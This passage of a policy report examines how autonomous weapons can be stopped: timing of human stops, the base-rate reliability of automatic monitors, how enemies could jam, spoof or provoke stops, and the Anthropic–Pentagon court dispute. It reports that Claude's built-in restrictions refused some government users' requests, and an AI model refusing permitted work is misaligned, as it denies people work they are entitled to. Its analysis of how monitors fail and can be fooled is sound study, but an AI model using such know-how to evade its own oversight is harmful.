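Even over land, context helps only if it reaches the operator. The video may show a farmer waving, but the operator will learn of a ceasefire that began ten minutes ago only if someone calls. People can also receive the decisive information and fail to use it in time, as happened on the Gettysburg after the radio call to stop shooting.

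### Ways to buy time

Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures to reduce automation bias. Some of these measures could also help a human stop the system sooner. The table applies three changes to the 11-second example, again with illustrative figures. "Spare time" is how much longer the munition's operator could take and still succeed. The last column counts the engagements the gun begins before the stop takes effect.

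| Change | Length of human stop | Munition: spare time | Gun: engagements begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 3 |
| Training halves the time to understand and decide | 9 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 3 |
| An alarm cuts the time to notice from 5 seconds to 1 | 7 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 2 |
| Training and an alarm | 5 seconds | 13.8 seconds | 2 |
| The gun waits 12 seconds between engagements | 11 seconds | Not applicable | 1 |

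In this example, training gives the munition's operator two more seconds but makes no difference to the gun. Its larger benefit may be getting people to question a wrong label at all. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to training, so their results do not prove that a course would produce the scepticism they found among experienced people. Reliance rose at moderate levels of background, which suggests that a short introduction could even make matters worse. Practice with realistic faults, including some in which the software is confidently wrong, seems likely to work better than general lessons about AI.

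Alarms save more time because they shorten the slowest step. But an alarm sounds only after the machine detects a problem, so it stays silent when the software labels a tractor as a tank with high confidence. The operator then has to notice the error unaided, in the cases where human judgement would add the most. A better display can help, for example by showing the operator a large, steady image of the vehicle before the software's label appears.

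Slowing the weapon down is the most effective of these changes where the situation allows it. If the munition announced each dive 15 seconds before starting it, the operator would have 33.8 seconds instead of 18.8, enough for even a very slow response. However, a real tank would also have 15 more seconds to reach cover. Liang and colleagues found that very long warning periods stop improving drivers' takeovers and can make them worse, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

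A 12-second wait between the gun's engagements would matter little against two missiles 30 seconds apart, as in the attack on the Stark. If two missiles arrived together, the wait would probably keep the gun from stopping the second.

The crew could also set the gun to fire only with their approval. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun can reach it only within the last 1.6 kilometres. If the radar detects the missile 15 kilometres away, the crew has about 45 seconds to decide before the missile comes within range. If the radar detects it only at the edge of the gun's range, the missile will hit in just over 5 seconds, which leaves the crew no time to approve firing. *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, written by Scherrenburg for a NATO centre on command and control, describes missile defences that can fire without further human input once every subsystem gives a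 "go" signal. These defences can also handle several threats at once, which would overwhelm an operator.

### NATO's work on human control

A research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) spent four years trying to define when human control of military AI is real rather than nominal. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, identifies 17 possible methods of ensuring control, including design guidelines, training, and measures of how well operators understand the situation. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* gives the release date as 14 January 2026. The group found no universal solution, according to a summary by Nordic Defence Sector.

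Boardman and McNeish explain in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that, under the group's working description of human control, people must be able to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence the system. They assess control on six dimensions: time to decide, freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A person can score well on one and badly on another. The sailor at the gun's console has a working switch and may understand the gun thoroughly, but has too little time. The munition's operator has more time but may know little about why the software chose the tractor.

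Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible or undesirable. An enemy may jam the link, there may be too many weapons for the available people to watch, or the information may be too complex to follow. They add that point defence, which is the frigate gun's role, may require responses too fast for a person. They propose that people instead exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how a system operates and by programming the conditions under which it must abort.

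Setting limits in advance gives the human operator time to decide. A frigate's captain could decide each morning whether the ship's gun may enter automatic mode, and could mark the lane that friendly helicopters use as off limits to fire. If a ceasefire began or the helicopters changed route, someone would have to update those settings before the gun next fired.

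## How reliable is an automatic stop?

An automatic stop works without an operator's attention, but it relies on a monitor that can tell a faulty mission from a sound one. When faults are rare, even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Stopping may still be the right response if failing to stop a faulty mission does much more harm than stopping a sound one.

### Why most alarms can be false

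Suppose that something goes wrong on 1 munition flight in 1,000, whether a broken part or a tractor mistaken for a tank. The monitor catches 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound flights. Over 100,000 flights, the results would be:

| | Faulty flights | Sound flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

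Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, come from a real fault. Sound flights outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so false alarms on just 1% of them swamp the real ones. As a formula:

P(fault, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The monitor is much more informative when it does not trigger, because the chance of a fault then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000.

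People often overlook how rare the faults were. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calls it particularly common with detectors of very rare events. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that computer intrusion detectors need a low false-alarm rate for this reason. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear understanding of how low that rate must be.

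Even specialists can underestimate how many false alarms a detector will produce. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base-rate fallacy. They preferred having analysts sift through the false alarms to risking a missed attack. Analysts cannot screen out false alarms this way with an automatic stop, because the weapon has already stopped by the time they look.

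Catching every fault would raise the share of correct alarms only from 9% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms from 1% of sound flights to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. The share also depends on where the munition flies. If heavy jamming caused faults on 1 flight in 20, 84% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless it is clear whether the rate is per check or per flight. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 24,000 checks in a forty-minute flight. To raise a false alarm on only 1% of flights, it could wrongly flag only about one check in 2.4 million if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which relaxes the requirement, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of checks would still stop almost every flight.

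### When to stop anyway

Let *p* be the probability of a fault once the monitor has fired. Stopping does harm if the flight was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false stop. Continuing does harm if there was a fault, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed stop. Stopping is better when:

*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_false

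which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a false one, the munition should stop whenever the chance that the alarm is right exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time exceeds this threshold, so the munition should stop, even though most of these stops will be unnecessary. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the munition should continue. At 9%, stopping is the better choice only if a missed stop is more than about ten times as bad as a false one.

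The rule assumes that stopping prevents the harm. Suppose the monitor triggers so late that the munition can pull up in only half the cases. This halves the benefit of stopping. If a missed stop is 20 times worse than a false one, the threshold for stopping rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. That is just above the 9.0% chance of a fault, so stopping is no longer quite worthwhile.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that calculating the cost of an intrusion detector may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. A new weapon presents the same difficulty because it has no service record from which to estimate how often it goes wrong.

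### Applying the rule to the munition and the gun

The table applies the threshold to our two weapons, using illustrative costs. In each case, the monitor has just signalled a fault, and there is a 9% chance that the fault is real.

| Situation | Cost of a false stop compared with a missed one | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition over farmland, no troops in danger | One-twentieth | 4.8% | Stop |
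| Munition attacking a tank that is firing on the platoon | Equal | 50% | Continue |
| Ship's gun on a quiet watch | One-hundredth | 1% | Stop |
| Ship's gun during a missile attack | Ten times as high | 91% | Continue |

On a quiet watch, a false stop of the gun matters only if a missile arrives before the crew restores the gun. If a missile hit would be ten times as bad as shooting down the helicopter, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack in that interval, the expected harm from a false stop is a hundredth of the harm from a missed one. During an attack, the missile is already on its way, so an alarm would have to be right about 91% of the time to justify stopping the gun. Confusion and jamming might also make faults more common, but even if they rose to 1 in 100, an alarm would be right only half the time.

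A gun with one fixed threshold would therefore be badly set for either the quiet watch or the attack. The captain could change the setting as the danger changed, but the crew of the Stark did not expect an attack until it was too late.

More reliable evidence can justify stopping the gun even under attack. Suppose the safety computer checks only whether the barrel points into the helicopters' lane, and its angle sensors cause a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 engagements without a fault. If faults occur in 1 engagement in 1,000 and the computer still catches 99% of them, about 99% of its alarms are correct. This is a strong argument for enforcing simple physical limits automatically, while treating a suspicious camera image more cautiously.

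The choice of safe state also changes the threshold at which the munition should stop. If it responds to an alarm by climbing and circling, a false stop may use only a few minutes of battery life. If that loss is a hundredth as bad as hitting the farmer, the threshold is about 1%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being correct is reason enough to circle. If the munition self-destructs instead, and that is a fifth as bad as hitting the farmer, the threshold is about 17%, and the same alarm would not justify it.

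### How monitors have performed in tests

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve robots, drones, cars and aircraft rather than weapons. Few of the monitors come close to the 99% and 1% in the example, and those that do were tested in simulation.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) describes a monitor that combines 44 rules for normal flight with a majority vote of five statistical models. In a flight simulator, it detected an average of 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. It caught over 99% of the problems caused by heavy wind and various sensor faults. These faults disturb a drone's measured behaviour, but a munition diving on a tractor by mistake may be flying normally, so this kind of monitor could miss it.

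A monitor that works well in simulation can perform much worse on a physical robot. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored the internal calculations of neural networks that control robot arms. For one network in simulation, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. On a real arm that had to place a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, their best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to the operator, who stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, leaving little to detect.

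Designers can trade missed failures for false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows this with FIPER, a monitor that looks for two warning signs: unfamiliar camera images and uncertainty about what the robot should do next. Across five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair, requiring both signs caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. Accepting either sign, with the same type of threshold, caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. A stricter setting that required both signs reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures.

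Some of FIPER's apparent skill may reflect how the tests were scored. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm once a run had lasted too long. On four of the five tasks, the clock matched or beat FIPER on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712.

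The clock did well because a successful run ended as soon as the robot finished, while a failing one often continued to the time limit. A late alarm was therefore usually right but of little use. On a score that rewards early warnings, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests have not yet shown that the alarms give useful warning when a failure begins, or that intervening helps. Early warning is vital for a munition, because an alarm in the last second of a dive would count as a success in some of these tests but come too late to save the farmer.

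Vision systems for landing aircraft do a task closer to target recognition. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that locates runways in 2,212 synthetic images. By a strict standard, it made errors on about 20% of them. Three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the error rate was still about 18%. The researchers consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

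The table gives each monitor's results and calculates how often its alarms would be right if faults occurred in 1 case in 1,000.

| Source | Test | Problems caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* | Simulated drone flights | 94% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 99% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Real robot arm, stove task | 73% | 13% | 0.6% |
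| Römer and colleagues | Five simulated and real robot tasks | 91% | 35% | 0.3% |
| Dario and colleagues | Synthetic runway images | 48% | 39% | 0.1% |

The comparison is rough because some tests count whole attempts and others count single images. At 0.3%, stopping is worthwhile only if a missed stop is nearly 400 times as bad as a false one. That ratio may be reasonable for a robot that can pause and try again, but much less so for a gun on a ship under attack.

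### What the tests leave out

Researchers need many failures to measure how well a monitor catches them, so their tests contain a far higher share of failures than normal service would. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With that mix, over 99% of the alarms from our example monitor would be correct, compared with 9% in service.

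Eighty successful runs are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 successful runs without a false alarm.

Some monitors come with a mathematical guarantee, but it may cover only one kind of error. Römer and colleagues set FIPER's thresholds using successful runs, so they can limit false alarms but cannot guarantee how many failures it will catch. Their limit applies only when conditions resemble those of the earlier runs, and it does not cover the type of threshold that produced the 91% result. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead uses simulated unsafe flights and lets the user choose an acceptable miss rate. Its alerts are meant to come a quarter of a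 second before the failure. Our munition would fall 12.5 metres in that time, but it needs 60 metres to pull out of a dive.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A monitor that misses 1% of faults in testing may miss far more in service, because whatever causes a fault can also blind the monitor. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 mission in 1,000. At the miss rate found in testing, a fault would go undetected in 1 mission in 100,000. If one fault in five has a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as smoke over the camera, a fault would go undetected in about 1 mission in 4,800, roughly 20 times as often.

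This kind of shared failure is most likely when the monitor uses the same sensors or model as the system it checks. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars that reads the internal calculations of the object-detection software. It is designed to catch objects the detector misses, which are dangerous because the car's planning software receives no sign that anything is missing. Tracking the calculations over several frames worked better than using one frame, but the monitor still depends on what the detector has computed.

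In Dario and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that read the runway network's internal calculations caught about as many errors on ordinary images as either of the other two monitors, with less than half as many false alarms. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the network's error rate rose to 82%, and this monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. A simpler monitor, which measured properties such as brightness and the number of edges, caught them all, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18% that the network had handled correctly.

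A separate sensor helps only if it can measure what has gone wrong. The third monitor in the experiment checked the aircraft's position and angle against permitted ranges, using data that did not come from the camera. Noise in the pictures therefore could not affect the monitor, but the monitor had no way to detect that noise. Similarly, smoke does not affect a munition's satellite receiver, but the receiver cannot distinguish a tractor from a tank.

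A monitor can also compare the outputs of several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that this approach detected inconsistencies in a self-driving car's perception, but the evaluation so far has been qualitative, and tests on public roads are still to come. Disagreement reveals an error only when at least one model gets the answer right.

### Turning "unintended behaviour" into a rule

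Pentagon and NATO principles call for the ability to stop systems that behave in unintended ways, but a monitor can check only conditions that somebody has specified. The Defense Innovation Board warned in 2019 that it may become harder to estimate when an AI system is failing or operating outside its intended conditions. It recommended that designers catalogue possible failures, including enemy manipulation, unmodelled influences and problems in how people and machines work together. Such a catalogue would help with foreseeable failures, but the Board also expected AI systems to fail "in surprising ways".

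Part of the difficulty is that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system must work, as Dario and colleagues point out. Even for runway detection, a relatively narrow task, their specification required clear daylight and no bad weather, but the monitor could not check the weather because the available data did not record it. Only about 64% of the images in the original training set met the limits on position and angle that the monitor could check.

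A system can also obey every safety limit and still do the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested vehicles with faults that made them miss a required checkpoint or reach it late. A monitor that checked only whether the vehicle was driving safely detected none of the faults. One that checked the current state of the mission detected 41%, but the mission success rate was 44%, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted whether each command would leave the mission achievable did improve the success rate.

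The intention behind a weapon's use can change during a mission. If a ceasefire begins while the munition is diving on a tank, its height, speed and camera image do not reflect the change, so the monitor would not detect it even with better measurements.

### What is not known about military systems

No armed force appears to have published the false-stop and missed-stop rates of the monitors on its autonomous weapons, or how often those weapons behave in unintended ways. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often an automatic stop is justified.

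Some of what the public knows about stops that go wrong comes from leaks. *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (Shelby Holliday and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025 when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day towing them to shore. *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* (The Daily Upside) puts the number that idled at more than a dozen.

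The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in an internal report seen by the Journal, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The published accounts do not show whether idling was a sensible response to bad inputs or a false stop.

Two months later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one crashed into it, according to The Japan Times (2025). The stall was apparently a software fault rather than a safety stop, but it shows that designers cannot assume a motionless boat is safe. Estimates of the harm from a false stop should therefore include the risk of collision.

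The Senate committee's draft defence bill proposes a central record of failures. The Pentagon could use that record to calculate a false-alarm rate only if it also counted the missions on which nothing went wrong.

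## Could an enemy or a supplier trigger or block the stop?

An enemy who jams a drone's radio link can prevent the operator from calling off an attack. If the drone breaks off automatically whenever it loses the link, the same jamming can protect every target in the area. The company that supplies a system's AI might also be able to disable it or make it refuse certain tasks. In 2026, two American courts reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could treat one company as a security risk for that reason.

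### The jamming dilemma

The dilemma mainly affects uncrewed weapons that operate at a distance. If a cable connects the frigate's gun to its console, jamming cannot block a hold-fire order. The loitering munition relies on radio, and the effect of jamming depends on how its operator supervises it. Jamming prevents the attack if the munition needs approval before each dive, but if it attacks unless the operator objects, the attack goes ahead because the objection never reaches it.

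Suppose a platoon launches 20 munitions that attack unless someone objects. One is about to hit a farmer's tractor, mistaking it for a tank, and the other 19 have valid targets. The enemy then jams all 20 links. If the munitions are programmed to stop when they lose their link, the farmer survives but the 19 valid attacks are lost. If they are programmed to continue, those 19 attacks go ahead, but nobody can stop the one on the farmer. Stopping all 20 is better only if hitting the farmer is more than 19 times as bad as losing one valid attack.

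An enemy may also feed false signals to a weapon's sensors, or take over the channel that carries its commands.

| Interference | Human stop | Automatic stop on lost link | Automatic stop based on onboard limits or sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The command does not arrive. | It triggers, even if the weapon is working properly. | Clocks and counters still work. A position limit may fail if it relies on satellite signals. |
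| False signals | The operator may stop a sound attack or allow a mistaken one. | It may not trigger if the link appears to be working. | It may trigger wrongly or miss a real fault. |
| Stolen command channel | The enemy can order a stop or cancel one. | It does not trigger, because the link still works. | It still works, unless the channel also gives access to its settings. |

False signals are a greater threat to the frigate's gun than jamming. If the gun stops attacking a target whenever it receives a friendly identification signal, an enemy who could imitate that signal could use it to protect a missile.

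### When a false stop pays the enemy

An enemy gains from provoking a false stop when doing so costs less than the stopped mission was worth. Since some attempts fail, the condition is:

cost of an attempt < chance that it works × value to the enemy of stopping the mission

For example, if a munition has an even chance of destroying a $3 million tank, stopping it saves the enemy $1.5 million on average. If an attempt to stop it costs $20,000 and works one time in five, the attempt is worthwhile whenever success would save more than $100,000, as it easily does here. A jammer that affects several munitions at once is even better value.

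By the same logic, an enemy has little to gain from interfering with the frigate's gun on a quiet watch. A false stop is useful to the enemy only when missiles are on the way, which is also when it does the ship most harm. False-stop rates measured in peacetime could therefore greatly underestimate the rate in battle.

Repeated false stops can also make a monitor useless. The monitor in the earlier flight example raised a false alarm on 1% of sound flights. If an enemy pushed that rate to 30%, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 9% to about 0.3%, and stopping would make sense only if a missed stop were at least about 300 times as bad as a false one. The crew might reasonably switch the monitor off, and real faults would then go undetected.

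### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

One response to jamming is to build weapons that can finish an attack without a communications link. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that states developing these weapons cite their ability to operate when jamming cuts communications. Creutz describes the war in Ukraine as a testing laboratory in which human oversight of some weapons is decreasing, but in May 2026 considered it unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

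By November there was stronger evidence. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an incident two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the area selected before launch.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

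This drone was not receiving commands from its operators, so Ukrainian forces had none to block and the operators could not have called it off. An area limit would not have helped if the building was close to the gas station. A monitor might have detected that the drone was too low, but it would also have needed a safe place to send the warhead.

These two incidents show that both sides have used drones that no operator could stop in flight. They do not establish how common such weapons are, or that the designers left out a link because of jamming. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone is jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Armies would therefore struggle to count false and missed stops on the missions with the heaviest interference.

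### Limits that need no link

Limits on time, area and number of attacks work without a radio link, which is one reason Boardman and McNeish favour setting them beforehand.

Area limits are the most vulnerable of these, since jamming can also block satellite positioning. Suppose the munition's search area is a square 2 kilometres on each side. If the munition turns back 75 metres inside the boundary, as in the earlier example, it can use 86% of the area. If it loses satellite positioning and its position error grows from 15 metres to 300, it has to turn back 360 metres inside, which leaves 41%. People outside the area remain protected, and the munition can still do part of its job. This works only if the munition detects that its position has become uncertain. If a false satellite signal gives it a wrong position that it treats as accurate, it may cross the boundary without stopping.

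An enemy could also exploit a limit on engagements. If the gun must hold fire after three, the enemy could send cheap decoys to use them up. The captain could raise the limit during an attack, but that would also allow more mistaken engagements.

### Independent sensors

Using several independent sensors makes deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the weapon combines them. Suppose an enemy tries to deceive every sensor and succeeds with each one 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chances of provoking a false stop and of blocking a needed one would be:

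| Rule for stopping | Chance of provoking a false stop | Chance of blocking a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 20% | 20% |
| Either of two sensors can stop the weapon | 36% | 4% |
| Both of two sensors must agree to stop it | 4% | 36% |
| Two of three sensors must agree to stop it | 10% | 10% |

With two sensors, making the stop harder for an enemy to block also makes it easier to trigger. For the munition over farmland, letting either sensor stop it would be better, since a missed stop is the worse error there. For the gun during a missile attack, requiring both sensors to agree would be safer. A third sensor improves protection against both blocking and triggering, but adds weight and cost, which matter more for a small munition than for a frigate.

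The figures also depend on the sensors failing independently, so a second camera would add much less protection than a sensor that measures something else, such as heat or distance.

### Authenticated commands

Authentication lets a weapon check that a command is genuine. The operator's terminal calculates a code from the message and a secret key, and the weapon ignores commands with the wrong code. Numbering the commands lets the weapon reject a genuine order to break off that an enemy has recorded and replayed later.

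This protects against forged stops, but it cannot get a real command through jamming. It also fails if the enemy obtains the key or takes over the operator's terminal. Designers can limit the damage by requiring stronger proof to restart the munition than to stop it, for example codes from two people. An enemy with one stolen key could then ground the munition but not send it back into an attack. For a gun defending a ship, a stop that is easy to trigger is dangerous, so both the stop and restart commands need strong protection.

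### Holding fire while continuing to fly

A partial safe state reduces what the enemy gains from a false stop. When the munition loses its link, it could hold fire but keep navigating until it leaves the jammed area, then prompt the operator to decide whether to resume. The HALO Act's rule on lost contact would allow this.

If nine out of ten munitions can resume their attack once the interference ends, a false stop saves the enemy $150,000 on average instead of $1.5 million. An attempt is still profitable if the enemy has to deceive only one sensor, because the saving needed to break even is then $100,000. If two of three sensors must agree, an attempt works about 10% of the time, and the break-even point rises to about $190,000. Both defences are therefore needed to make the attempt unprofitable, and even together they would not be enough if one attempt affected several munitions.

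The munition can wait only as long as its battery lasts, so an enemy who jams it for forty minutes still prevents the attack. Waiting does not help the frigate's gun, because the enemy wants it to hold fire while a missile approaches.

### What a supplier can control

A supplier that can shut down a running system remotely can impose a human stop from outside the military. A supplier can also train an AI model to refuse some tasks, which works more like an automatic stop whose conditions the company chose. A contract that forbids certain uses does not stop the system, although the company could refuse to keep supplying it if the customer broke the terms.

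The US government's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, involved all these forms of influence. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

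The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and formalised it on 3 March.

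Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote the supporting memo. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He was concerned partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working". Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

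### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She relied on evidence the government did not rebut that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask Claude or enforce its ban on certain uses by technical means. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

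Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why these tests would fail to find hidden biases. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

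Lin held that the law in this case covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's other actions, including continuing to negotiate after the designation, seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

### The appeals court ruling

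Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a broader 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. The court upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

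The majority did not require proof of bad intent. It read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

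There was some evidence that such training could interfere with government work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Lin's ruling describes one case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the limits were malicious.

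Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, highlights her concern that any contractor willing to enforce contractual limits could now count as a security risk. A supplier might then avoid stating limits openly, even when it knows its product is unreliable for a particular use.

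The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, presents the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on technology can endanger operations even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is a reasonable point about stops in general, since a unit that loses its software during an attack suffers the same harm whatever the company's motive.

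The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The appeals court's ruling leaves the second designation in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

Neither case is necessarily over. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case there, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as ongoing in November. On 20 November,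 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

### Guarding against a supplier's stop

On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not have stopped Claude partway through a military operation. It could influence Claude through the next version, which the Pentagon could test before using. Tests would probably catch a model that openly refused a whole type of task, but they could easily miss a refusal that occurred only in rare conditions, especially if someone had deliberately hidden it.

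This concern applies to every AI supplier, including those that allow all lawful uses of their models. The Pentagon can reduce it by running models on computers the supplier cannot reach, keeping the last approved version, and having a second supplier ready. An older version would gradually become outdated, as the appeals court pointed out, but it would give the military time to investigate a replacement that behaved strangely.

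The June 2026 presidential memorandum bars suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. This rule applies more directly to a remote shutdown than to a refusal that the supplier trained into the model before delivery. Under the rule, a supplier would need the government's approval to switch off a deployed system even if it discovered a dangerous fault in it.

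## Who is responsible for a stop, or for a failure to stop?

The laws of war already oblige attackers to stop certain attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The provision does not specify who must notice the problem or who must act on it.

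The duty covers the loitering munition that dives on a farmer's tractor but not the friendly helicopter near the frigate, because the protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary. Even if the ship's gun were tracking a civilian airliner, paragraph 2(b) might not apply directly. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that the article requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice, is more detailed.

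### To whom must it become apparent?

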